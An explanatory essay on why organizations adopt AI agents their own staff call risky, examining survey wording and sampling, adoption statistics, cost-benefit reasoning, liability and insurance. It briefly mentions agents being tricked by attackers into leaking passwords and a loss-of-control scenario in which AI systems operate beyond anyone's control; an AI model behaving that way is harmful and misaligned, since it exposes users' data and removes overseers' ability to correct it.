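# Why organizations adopt technologies their own staff rate as dangerous

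## What does it mean to adopt a technology that staff rate as dangerous?

SailPoint (2025), which sells identity-security software, surveyed technology professionals and found that 96% considered AI agents a growing security risk. According to the same respondents, 98% of organizations planned to expand their use of agents within the next year.

Organizations in many fields have bought or built technologies that their own staff called dangerous, and economists, sociologists and management researchers have tried to explain why. AI is an unusual case because some of the people who warn of catastrophe work at the companies that make it. Several words in the question are ambiguous, so it's easy to see a contradiction when two groups are just talking about different things.

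An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, instead of only producing text or images for a person to use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) identifies this ability to act as the one important difference from earlier generative AI. When a chatbot drafts a bad refund email, a person can catch the mistake before sending it, but an agent with access to the mail server and the payment system can send the email and pay the refund itself.

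A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. California's legislators needed a more precise definition for SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, and based it on computing power. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" one also has revenues above $500 million a year. The number of operations measures the size of a training run and only indirectly what the model can do, so the everyday meaning is safer to use.

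### Dangerous to whom?

People who all tick "dangerous" on a survey may have different harms in mind. Suppose a company buys an agent that answers customer complaints and issues refunds. A support worker may call it dangerous because it could take over the job, and a security engineer because an attacker could trick it into handing over passwords. The privacy officer may be thinking of the customers whose records could leak. A researcher at the lab that built the underlying model may be thinking of what a much stronger successor could do to everyone.

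The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, without specifying who suffers it.

The dangers to workers include layoffs and the effects of using the tool itself. *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, Boston Fed, 2026) found that 60% of US workers in December 2025 expected AI-related layoffs or fewer jobs in their industry, but just over 10% worried about losing their own job to AI. In Henley Business School's *AI attitudes* (2026), a survey of 2,900 full-time UK workers, 42% worried about becoming dependent on AI tools and 35% about losing skills over time, a loss their employers might not notice for years.

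The dangers that managers have to write down are dangers to the organization. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in their annual filings, up from 12% in 2023. Reputation was the most common concern, at 38%, and 20% cited cybersecurity. Many also mentioned legal and regulatory trouble. All of these are losses to the firm, partly because companies write the filings for investors, and a harm to a stranger belongs in one mainly if it could lead to a lawsuit or a scandal. The filings are therefore better evidence of which dangers executives have to answer for than of which ones they privately worry about.

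Harm to people outside the organization that made the decision is an external cost. Examples include a person losing money to a scam written with AI, or a hospital contractor's agent leaking a patient's records. SB 53 covers only the most extreme harms of this kind. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), quotes the law's definition of "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

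Some technologies pose a still larger danger, to humanity as a whole. One such danger is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) defines as a scenario where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Because the harm would be so severe, even a modest disagreement about probability can leave two people far apart on the risk.

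Staff and managers can easily weigh different items from this range. Liebowitz, Ko and Eszes (2026), in INFORMS's *The AI Divide at Work*, reviewed earlier surveys and attribute much of the difference between employers and employees to employees' fears about privacy and job security. The executives they interviewed talked mostly about data management, governance and effects on customers, but all came from leading companies in Hungary, so the interviews are more of an illustration than a measurement. Rank also affects how threatened people feel. Fortune (2026) reported a global survey by the payroll company ADP in which 18% of workers without management duties felt their job was safe, compared with 35% of top executives. Most executives didn't feel secure either, but a manager deciding on a new system is somewhat less likely to feel personally threatened than the people who will work alongside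 it.

People who agree about which harm is at stake can still disagree about the risk. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, reviewed studies of how executives think about risk and concluded that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates. Managers focus more on critical performance targets, and they distinguish sharply between gambling and taking risks, which they see as part of the job. If an engineer raises the estimated yearly chance of a serious breach from 2% to 6%, the estimated risk triples, but a manager may not consider the change relevant to the decision.

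### Raters, deciders and users

The person who judges the danger (the rater) and the person with authority to adopt (the decider) are often different people. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983), the standard textbook on how new ideas spread, sorts adoption decisions by who makes them. In an optional decision, each individual chooses. In a collective decision, the members reach a consensus. In an authority decision, a few people with power, status or technical expertise choose, and everyone else carries it out. Rogers thought collective and authority decisions were probably much more common than optional ones in formal organizations such as factories, schools and government offices. In one of the book's examples, an office worker may have little or no say in whether the firm buys word-processing equipment.

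A headline about worried staff and eager organizations doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is being inconsistent, because the people who are worried may not be the ones who sign the contract.

Individuals may still have a choice, however, after their organization buys a technology. A professor may be free to use a word processor or ignore it, but only after the department chair has bought one. Rogers calls this a contingent decision, and a lot of workplace AI probably fits that category. In *Organizational and Individual Innovation Decisions in an Interorganizational System*, a study of government health workers in Bihar, India, Fu, Shumate and Contractor similarly distinguish people who adopt on behalf of an agency from people who decide only about their own work. The same person can also fill both roles, so a head of security who rates AI agents as risky may also have approved them.

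Stated risk is what people say about a danger when asked, as distinct from what they do about it. It doesn't track exposure very closely. Gallup found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to fear displacement, but also that two workers with similar exposure may report different levels of concern. Gallup attributes much of that difference to managers and workplace conditions. If so, danger ratings partly reflect the workplace. Ratings are also easy to give, whereas acting on one can mean refusing an assignment or annoying a boss, so someone can sincerely call AI agents a risk and still leave one running overnight.

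Adoption also differs from depth of use. Rogers defines adoption as a decision to make full use of an innovation, which combines the two. It's clearer to define adoption as the organization's decision to use a technology at all, and to measure separately how much it then uses it. The difference matters in one of Rogers's own cases, hybrid corn, a new kind of seed that yielded about 20% more per acre. In 1941 the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 Iowa farmers about it. The average farmer first planted it on a small trial plot and took another three or four years to switch all his corn acreage. A yes-or-no survey in the first of those years would have counted him the same as a neighbor whose corn was all hybrid.

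Similarly, one firm may let a single team use an agent for meeting notes while another lets its agents move money. Both can truthfully answer that they use agents and plan to expand. There is little contradiction in worrying seriously about a technology while using it only on a trial scale, since that is roughly how a cautious firm would behave. Use can also fall short of what the decider intended. Rogers observes that authority decisions generally produce the fastest adoption, but people often get around them during implementation. In another of the book's examples, a US federal law required seat belts in all new cars from 1968 but didn't require anyone to fasten them.

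### Builders and buyers

A lab that trains a model and a bank that buys access to it have both "adopted AI", but they've made different decisions. The builder decides whether to develop and release a system, while the buyer decides whether to use it, what data to connect it to, and which actions to permit. Bengio and colleagues' *Singapore Consensus* describes responsibility for managing the risks of agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and the open-source world, and adds that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

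A lab's researchers may know how a model behaved in training and in unpublished tests, but they know little about how a particular bank has set up its permissions. The bank's security team knows the permissions but has to take the model largely on trust. If someone at the bank warns about leaked passwords, a colleague can therefore act on it the same afternoon. A lab employee's warning about loss of control has to reach a decision-maker in another organization before it can affect a purchase, and that person may reasonably think that cancelling one contract would give up all of the benefit and remove almost none of the danger.

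Labs also adopt the systems they build. Bengio and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations. A lab employee's warning may therefore concern whether to build a system or whether to rely on it, which are separate questions.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

With the terms fixed, there are five main candidates for why organizations go ahead:

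- The survey misleads: its wording, or the choice of people who answer it, produces a gap larger than the real one.
- The risk is worth taking: the decider knows about the danger and expects the benefits to outweigh it.
- Competitors compel it: the decider would prefer to wait but won't let rivals go first.
- The danger has come to seem normal, through a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance.
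- The warning never reached the decider, or reached the decider and changed nothing.

More than one can be true of the same organization. They do predict different things.

If the survey is misleading, the gap between staff's risk ratings and their organizations' adoption plans should shrink when researchers measure it differently, even if the organizations don't change. Researchers could survey a broader sample of staff, ask people to rank agents against the other risks they handle, or replace stated plans with spending records and usage logs. Asking staff whether they would halt the rollout would reveal more than asking whether agents are a "growing risk", because people can agree that a risk is growing without thinking it's too great. If many would halt the rollout and their organizations continue anyway, the gap is real.

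If organizations adopt a dangerous technology because they judge the risk worth taking, their behavior should show that they weighed it. They should adopt it most deeply where the benefit is large or mistakes are easy to undo, spend money on safeguards, and cut back when bad news arrives. Staff who rate the danger as high should often support the rollout anyway. Adopting agents that draft memos and agents that control payments at the same pace would be evidence against this explanation. A decision can benefit the firm precisely because outsiders bear the losses, so showing that the firm chose rationally doesn't show that the choice was good for everyone else.

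An organization under competitive pressure should adopt a technology soon after its rivals do, largely regardless of its own test results, and slow down if it's confident that they will too. Organizations without rivals should hold back more. Copying can produce much the same timing, though. According to Rogers, most individuals evaluate an innovation through the opinions of near-peers who have already adopted it, not through scientific research. To tell the two motives apart, we can look at how decision-makers respond when they learn that their rivals had no special knowledge, since this removes the reason to copy those rivals but not the fear of losing customers to them.

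If people have come to see the danger as normal, precautions should loosen while the technology stays as hazardous as before. The best evidence would be a dated series of exceptions to a safety rule, each defended on the ground that nothing went wrong last time. Johann Rehberger, whom Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, sees this in companies that mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Newcomers should also be more alarmed than veterans. A survey in which nearly everyone reports alarm fits this explanation poorly, since people who have stopped noticing a danger shouldn't name it when asked. The explanation could still hold if people keep naming the danger but stop acting on it, so what they do about precautions matters more here than how they rate the risk.

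Emails, minutes and interviews can sometimes show whether a warning reached the decider, and when. If staff told a polling firm about a danger but never told their boss, the boss didn't get the warning. If the boss replied to a warning and adopted the technology anyway, the decision needs another explanation, which could be the expected benefits, competition from rivals or habit. A stronger test would compare similar decisions made with and without a warning. If adoption happens because warnings don't get through, we would expect organizations that received one in time to delay, redesign or buy less. If they adopt as quickly and extensively as the rest, getting more warnings to the people in charge won't help much.

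## How much of the gap between worry and adoption comes from the surveys?

SailPoint's survey found 96% worried about AI agents and 98% planning to expand their use, which its press release called "a striking paradox". The survey questions, which the company also published, make the paradox look much smaller.

### The 96% and the 98%

The 96% figure comes from one question in SailPoint's full report, *AI agents* (2025): "In your experience, are AI agents a growing security risk?" 66% of respondents chose "Yes", 30% chose "No, but they will be in the future", and 4% chose "No, and this won't change in the future". SailPoint added the 30% to the 66%, so nearly a third of the people counted in the 96% had answered no.

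SailPoint disclosed the split in the report's summary and used the 66% in its list of key findings and on a product page, *AI agents are driving growth*. But the press release gave only the 96%. In the news coverage, CFO Dive reported that about two-thirds saw an immediate risk and 30% expected one later, while TechRadar's *Love and hate* gave only the 96%.

SailPoint measured planned adoption by listing a dozen or so departments and asking which of them "will deploy new solutions that utilize AI agents" over the next 12 months. Only 2% of respondents ticked the option for none, and the 98% is evidently everyone else, so a company counts even if only one team plans to try one new product. No single department got more than 38%, so a typical respondent had a few teams in mind rather than the whole company. The published chart also has no "I don't know" option, although 5% of respondents couldn't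 say whether their company used agents at all and presumably didn't know much about next year's plans.

Wording seems to have mattered even within this one survey. When SailPoint asked whether agents were a growing risk, 34% said no, at least for now. When it asked what makes an agent a security risk and offered a list of reasons, only 1% ticked the option that agents aren't a risk. These answers can be consistent, because someone could think agents are a steady risk rather than a growing one. But the second question assumes that agents are a risk, and it's easier to tick a few plausible reasons than to reject the question.

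### Who answered

Dimensional Research, a marketing research firm, ran the survey for SailPoint and collected 353 complete responses in return for a token payment. Every respondent had security responsibilities at a company with at least 1,000 employees, and 42% worked at companies with more than 10,000. About two-thirds were responsible for identity and access management, the kind of product SailPoint sells. The press release recommends "comprehensive identity security solutions" as the remedy. SailPoint therefore has an obvious reason to prefer the larger of two available numbers, though that doesn't make the answers false.

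These respondents may well be right about the risk, since a security engineer knows more about stolen credentials than someone in marketing does. But because their job is to look for threats, they are not representative of technology professionals in general, and even less so of staff as a whole.

The invitation probably also affected who took part. Dimensional Research invited people to a survey about their company's use of AI agents, and someone whose company had none would have had little reason to accept. That could partly explain why 82% of respondents said their companies already used agents. A random sample of 353 would put the 66% within about five points of the true figure, but this sample wasn't random. That margin also doesn't account for any error caused by people declining, and SailPoint doesn't report how many did.

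The respondents' seniority matters most for interpreting the gap. Of the respondents, 18% were executives, 53% were directors or managers, and only 29% were ordinary team members. Since 71% were bosses, many of whom may have had a say in the deployments they were describing, the survey shouldn't be read as a split between worried staff and eager bosses.

### How much must the two answers overlap?

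SailPoint didn't publish the share of respondents who gave both answers, but it must be at least 94%. If 96% hold one view and 98% report expansion plans, then 4% don't hold the view and 2% don't report plans. Even if those are entirely different people, only 6% didn't give both answers. In general, if a% give one answer and b% give another, the smallest possible overlap is a + b − 100, or zero if that is negative, and the largest is the smaller of a and b.

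The minimum overlap drops quickly as the percentages fall. If 60% of respondents were worried and 60% worked at expanding organizations, anywhere from 20% to 60% of respondents could be in both groups. A headline with two 60s might sound nearly as paradoxical as one with 96 and 98, but readers could learn very little from it about whether the worried people work at the expanding organizations.

If we count only the 66% who saw a growing risk at the time, instead of the 96%, the guaranteed overlap falls from 94% to 64%, which is still most of the sample.

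The arithmetic works only if the same people answered both questions, and SailPoint doesn't say how many people answered each one. Although 18% said that their company didn't use agents or that they didn't know, only 2% said that nothing had been deployed when SailPoint asked which teams were using agents. Dimensional Research may have put some of the later questions only to people whose companies already had agents. If the 98% covers only the other 82% of the sample, it amounts to about 80% of everyone surveyed, and the guaranteed overlap with the 66% falls to about 46%.

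Even the full 94% wouldn't be a contradiction, because people can call something "a growing security risk" without saying how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or whether it outweighs the benefits. Suppose an agent saves a company $300,000 a year, and the yearly chance that it causes a $2 million breach rises from 1% to 2%. The expected yearly loss doubles from $20,000 to $40,000 but stays well below the savings, so a security manager could truthfully call this a growing risk and still approve the expansion.

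The word "growing" makes the two answers even easier to reconcile. A company that goes from ten agents to a hundred has more agents that an attacker could trick, even if each one is as safe as before. Its security team would be right to say that the risk is growing because the company is expanding its use, so SailPoint's two questions may partly measure the same expansion.

### Developers use AI heavily and trust it conditionally

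Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has no security product to sell and asks the same people about their use of AI and their trust in it. Its *Developer Survey 2026* drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Among respondents, 80% used AI for at least an hour a day, 62% had a favorable attitude to using it at work, and about 22% had an unfavorable one.

Because 80% and 22% add up to 102%, at least 2% of developers must both dislike AI and use it for an hour a day, whereas the SailPoint figures required an overlap of at least 94%. In principle, nearly all the critics could be people who hardly use AI. They probably aren't, because *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), a Stack Overflow blog post about the same survey, reports that 71% of daily users viewed AI at least somewhat positively. The other 29% were neutral, negative or unsure, so there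 are reluctant users, but they're a minority.

The trust figures are harder to interpret. Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". It's unlikely that trust nearly tripled in a year. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* describes the 2025 figure, which it gives as 33%, as the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code. In 2026 the respondents chose among statements about when they trust AI:

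- 48% trust it when they can easily verify the output.
- 16% trust it for low-risk work only.
- 16% trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions.
- 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.
- 12% don't trust it for most work tasks.

The 87% includes everyone except the last group and the few who were unsure or don't use AI. Someone who says "I trust it when I can check it" would reasonably have answered no to a 2025 question about whether AI is accurate. Depending on which answers we count as trust, the share of developers who trust AI is 87%, 23% or 7%.

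Unlike a single trust score, the 2026 answers help explain how heavy use and low trust can go together. According to Stack Overflow's blog post, 67% of developers who work with AI use it to write code in areas they already know, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the ones customers depend on. Programmers who know the code well can see when the AI is wrong, and a mistake on a live system does much more damage, so developers seem to use AI mostly where they don't need to trust it much.

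These figures have their own sampling problem. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide. Many also skip questions. Only 14,304 answered the one about trust, fewer than half of all respondents. If developers who were tired of AI skipped the AI questions, the 62% is too high.

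### How many organizations have adopted AI?

Adoption is no easier to measure than worry. At the end of 2025, careful surveys put AI adoption in the United States anywhere from 18% to 78%. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economist Jeffrey Allen compares three of these surveys and explains that they counted different things.

The lowest figure comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out to US businesses every two weeks. That figure is a share of firms, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The 78% comes from the Atlanta Fed's survey of senior executives, the Survey of Business Uncertainty. It is roughly the share of the labor force working at firms that have adopted AI. Only 0.9% of firms have 250 or more employees, but they account for 56% of employment and adopt AI more often.

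The share of firms that use AI can be very different from the share of workers employed at those firms. For example, if 99 shops have five workers each, one company has 500, and only that company uses AI, then 1% of firms have adopted it, but about half of all workers are at a firm that has.

Allen thinks differences in who is sampled and what is counted probably explain most of the variation. They can't be the whole explanation, because weighting the Census survey by employment closes only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applied this weighting to responses from November 2025 to January 2026, and the share rose from 18% to 32%, which covers 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. The other 46 must come from something else, such as the wording of the questions, the choice of firms, or the people who answered for them.

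The wording of survey questions could well explain part of the gap. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%. Allen found that the rate rose most in manufacturing (by 159%) and least in professional services (by 47%), which would make sense if factories use AI in the office before they use it on the production line.

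The old wording may also have misled people about the trend. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which adoption by large companies appeared to be falling. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart a year later. About 12% of companies with at least 250 employees had answered yes in September 2025. Under the new wording, about 30% answered yes by February 2026 and 40% by October. The rise from 30% to 40% reflects growth in adoption, since the question stayed the same. The rise from 12% to 30% combines growth with the effect of the new wording, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

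The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The Bureau now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. So far the change seems to have had little effect on how many say yes. In the figures compiled in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 24.6% of businesses reported using AI in the last survey before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. Among health care businesses the share dropped by three points, but it had dropped by as much between January and February, when the wording stayed the same.

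The share of "Do not know" answers rose from 10% or 11% in late 2025, according to Allen, to 13.9% after the renaming, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). IBTimes UK notes that no one has established a link between the renaming and the rise. The Bureau replaced its list of examples at the same time, adding marketing, coding and pricing, so the effect of the new name would be hard to isolate.

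Survey results also depend on who answers. An executive may know about a company-wide contract but not about the employee who pastes spreadsheets into a free chatbot. Allen cites early surveys that found a fair amount of employee use without management's knowledge or approval, but doubts that this still explains much of the difference between surveys, since executives themselves now report such high adoption.

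Payment records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to remember or interpret anything. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, in which more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The businesses in Ramp's data may not resemble the average American firm. The index also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and it doesn't measure how much businesses use what they've paid for.

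By most accounts, executives and workers don't use AI very much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia about their firms. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. According to Allen, 41% of US workers use generative AI at work and 12% use it daily. Allen also cites a mid-2025 Gallup survey that found daily use of AI at just 8%.

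| What the figure counts | When | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | Late 2025 | about 10% | Tabarrok |
| US firms using AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| The same question, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers using generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
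| US workers using it daily | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| US labor force at firms that use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Firms in four countries that use AI, according to executives | Published 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI | September 2026 | over 50% | St. Louis Fed |

The gap between worry and adoption can look wide or narrow depending on which figures are compared. A high figure for worry seems to contradict the 78% adoption figure, but fits with the 12% who use AI daily if the workforce is cautious. A fair comparison requires asking the same people about both worry and adoption for the same technology, which SailPoint and Stack Overflow at least attempted.

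SailPoint's 98% also includes plans, which can fail. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, reported by TechInformed, compared their answers with later use. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 their expectations were much more accurate: just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The totals could match even if many firms guessed wrong in both directions, but they suggest that inflated plans no longer explain much of the gap.

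### Wording and selection in surveys about extinction

Estimates of the most extreme danger from AI also depend on whom researchers ask and how. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, for example, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

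These medians are the wrong way round, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so the medians might differ a little by chance, especially as people tend to give round numbers like 5% and 10%. A framing effect, where the wording changes the answer, is more likely. "Inability to control" suggests a concrete story, which can feel more probable than a vague category that includes it. The figures are three years old and no longer a guide to what researchers believe, but there's no reason to think that newer respondents are immune to framing.

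The choice of respondents can matter far more than this. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the talk. Beforehand, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the median for AI researchers in 2023.

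Kestin and Soares rightly don't attribute all of that difference to selection. They had added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably pushed the answers up. They also offered seven ranges, whereas Grace and colleagues let people write in any number, and AI had advanced a lot between the two surveys.

Another of their questions gives a cleaner comparison, because several surveys have used exactly the same words. It asks whether mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 93% of the audience for Soares's talk, again surveyed before it started. Some of the spread could be a change in opinion over time. The groups differ too, since only 28% of the audience members in the analysis were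 students, faculty or university staff. But those members didn't answer significantly differently from the rest of the audience. The choice to attend therefore probably explains a good part of the 53-point gap between the audience and the undergraduates, since people who go to a lecture with that title mostly have a view already.

Timing also mattered. After a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation with counterarguments, and audience questions, the median rose to the 60–80% range, though the size of that increase partly reflects the wide answer ranges. The mean rose by only six points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Those who knew little about the subject changed their answers most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. A company that surveys its staff just after a security briefing or a well-publicized breach should expect something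 similar.

### Agreeing, looking good and not answering

Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. They can measure it by giving half of the sample the opposite statement. If 90% agree that agents are a growing risk and 40% of a similar group agree that agents are getting safer, at least some people are acquiescing. SailPoint used only one version of its question, so we can't tell how much of the 66% is acquiescence. The same goes for its finding that 92% consider governance of agents critical to security. That came from a yes-or-no question, and probably few security professionals would answer no.

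Respondents may also give answers that make them look good, a tendency called social desirability bias. This could plausibly inflate both the concern and the deployment plans in SailPoint's paradox. A security manager who says that agents pose no risk sounds negligent, while saying that no team will deploy anything new makes the company sound as if it is falling behind. Anonymity would help, but people also like to see themselves as competent.

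Allen suggests that this bias has probably changed direction. When generative AI first became popular, companies worried about its security, and employees may have been reluctant to admit to using it. More recently, senior leaders may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI to improve efficiency. If so, reported adoption has grown partly because people are more willing to report it. Allen says this possibility needs more research, and nobody seems to have estimated the size of the effect.

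Nonresponse is easier to quantify. The Harvard figures come from the 89 people who completed both surveys, about half of the audience. Of these, 83 (93%) agreed about the global priority, so if everyone else in the room had disagreed, the true share would have been 46%. That's very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents. The Census survey has the same weakness. It goes to about 200,000 businesses at a time and was getting around 20,000 responses in late 2025. Statisticians can correct for the size and industry of the firms that don't reply, but businesses with something to report about AI may also be more willing to fill in the form, which is harder to correct for.

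Hidden use makes surveys understate adoption, while pressure on executives makes them overstate it, so a perfect survey wouldn't necessarily make the gap disappear.

### What survives

The least supported idea is that ordinary staff fear AI while their bosses do not. Most of SailPoint's worried respondents were managers. On jobs, Yotzov and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Executives expected AI to cut employment at their own firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

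The surveys give better evidence of a gap between worry and precautions. SailPoint asked whether companies had governance policies specifically for AI agents, and only 44% did. Another 39% expected to have them within six months, 14% expected to take longer, and 3% had no plans. Only 52% said their company could track and audit all the data its agents accessed. Questions about what an organization has done leave less room for interpretation than the word "risk", though respondents can still get the facts wrong.

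The overlap arithmetic also works for three answers. Of these security professionals, 66% already saw a growing risk, 56% worked at a company without a policy for it, and 98% expected their company to make new deployments. These add up to 220%, and the minimum overlap among three answers is whatever exceeds 200%. If everyone answered all three questions, at least 20% must have given all three answers, and as many as 56% could have.

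Most of those companies were deploying the technology first and planned to write a policy later. This could be a sensible way to learn about a new technology or a sign that nobody was willing to slow down. SailPoint doesn't report asking respondents whether they would have stopped the rollout if they could, so we can't tell which from its survey.

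## When is it rational to adopt a technology known to be dangerous?

Hospitals buy X-ray machines knowing that radiation can cause cancer. Their radiographers know this especially well, so they step behind a screen before taking an image. The screen reduces their dose but doesn't eliminate it, and the remaining danger is worth accepting because the machines find tumors and broken bones. If a survey found that 96% of radiographers considered radiation dangerous and 98% of hospitals planned to buy more machines, the two findings would be consistent.

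AI agents could be a similar case. There is some reason to expect the dangerous technologies in use to be unusually useful. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that activities with little benefit are unlikely to be very risky, because society would ban them if they were. This argument is stronger for old technologies than for new ones, because people need time to discover the harms.

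### The decision as an inequality

An organization that cares only about its own expected gains and losses should adopt a technology if

B > p × L

where B is the benefit to the organization, p is the probability of an incident, and L is the loss that the organization itself would bear. The danger is all on the right-hand side. Staff can be correct that p or L is large, and adoption can still pay if B is large enough.

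Suppose a company expects a $10 million benefit from deploying agents, with a 5% chance of a serious incident. The incident would cost the company $20 million and cost outsiders, such as customers whose records leak, $300 million. The company's own expected loss is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, so it expects to gain $9 million and deploys the agents. But when outsiders' losses are included, the expected loss is 5% of $320 million, or $16 million, which exceeds the benefit by $6 million.

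With these figures, the company gains from adopting at any probability below 50%, but adoption is worthwhile overall only below about 3%. Between those two thresholds, an engineer who says the project is too dangerous and a manager who says it's profitable can both be right. Better information wouldn't necessarily settle their disagreement. If the engineer proved that the real probability was 30%, the company's expected loss would rise to $6 million, but it would still go ahead.

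The company's expected loss of $1 million is the average of a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing $20 million. A small firm that couldn't survive losing $20 million might sensibly refuse a bet that looks good on average.

Controls also change the calculation. Suppose the company could cut the probability from 5% to 1% by spending $2 million on permissions, monitoring and human approval.

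| Choice | Expected net gain to the company | Expected net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Don't adopt | $0 | $0 |
| Adopt without controls | $9 million | −$6 million |
| Adopt with controls | $7.8 million | $4.8 million |

Adopting with controls is the best choice overall, but the company does better without them, because they cost $2 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $0.8 million. In this example the company isn't wrong to adopt the technology, but it causes harm by doing so without controls.

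### What liability and insurance change

Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders, which moves some of the $300 million into L. If the company had to pay all of it, its column in the table would match everyone's, and it would adopt with controls. Even fairly weak liability could change a company's precautions, because the controls become worth buying once the company bears more than 10% of the outside losses. Adopting without controls would still be profitable on average until the company's share passed 60%.

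The argument assumes that victims can find out who harmed them and prove it, and that the company can pay. A startup worth $40 million can't lose more than $40 million, however many strangers it harms. Its expected loss without controls is $2 million, and the controls would save it only $1.6 million, so it skips them even under full liability. Liability has the same weakness for every company when the harm is large enough to bankrupt any of them.

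Insurance can fix part of this problem if the insurer charges for the risk. An insurer that expected to pay out $16 million would charge at least that much, and the company would either drop the project or buy the controls to get a lower premium. But insurance can also encourage adoption. A firm that couldn't survive a $20 million loss can pay a bit over $1 million to insure against it. And if the premium doesn't depend on what the company does with AI, the company can deploy as many agents as it likes while the insurer bears the added risk.

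Many ordinary business policies have worked roughly that way. They didn't mention AI, so they may have covered it by default, which insurers call silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how insurers are now withdrawing this coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, filed optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own. According to Carrier Management (2026), the broadest standard exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Berkley's version, for policies that protect directors and professionals, reportedly excludes any use or development of AI.

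An insurer can file an exclusion without using it. In July 2026, Carrier Management reported that nobody yet knew how many insurers would add the new wording to their policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer it interviewed, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for the risk instead. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* found that the London market hadn't followed the American one.

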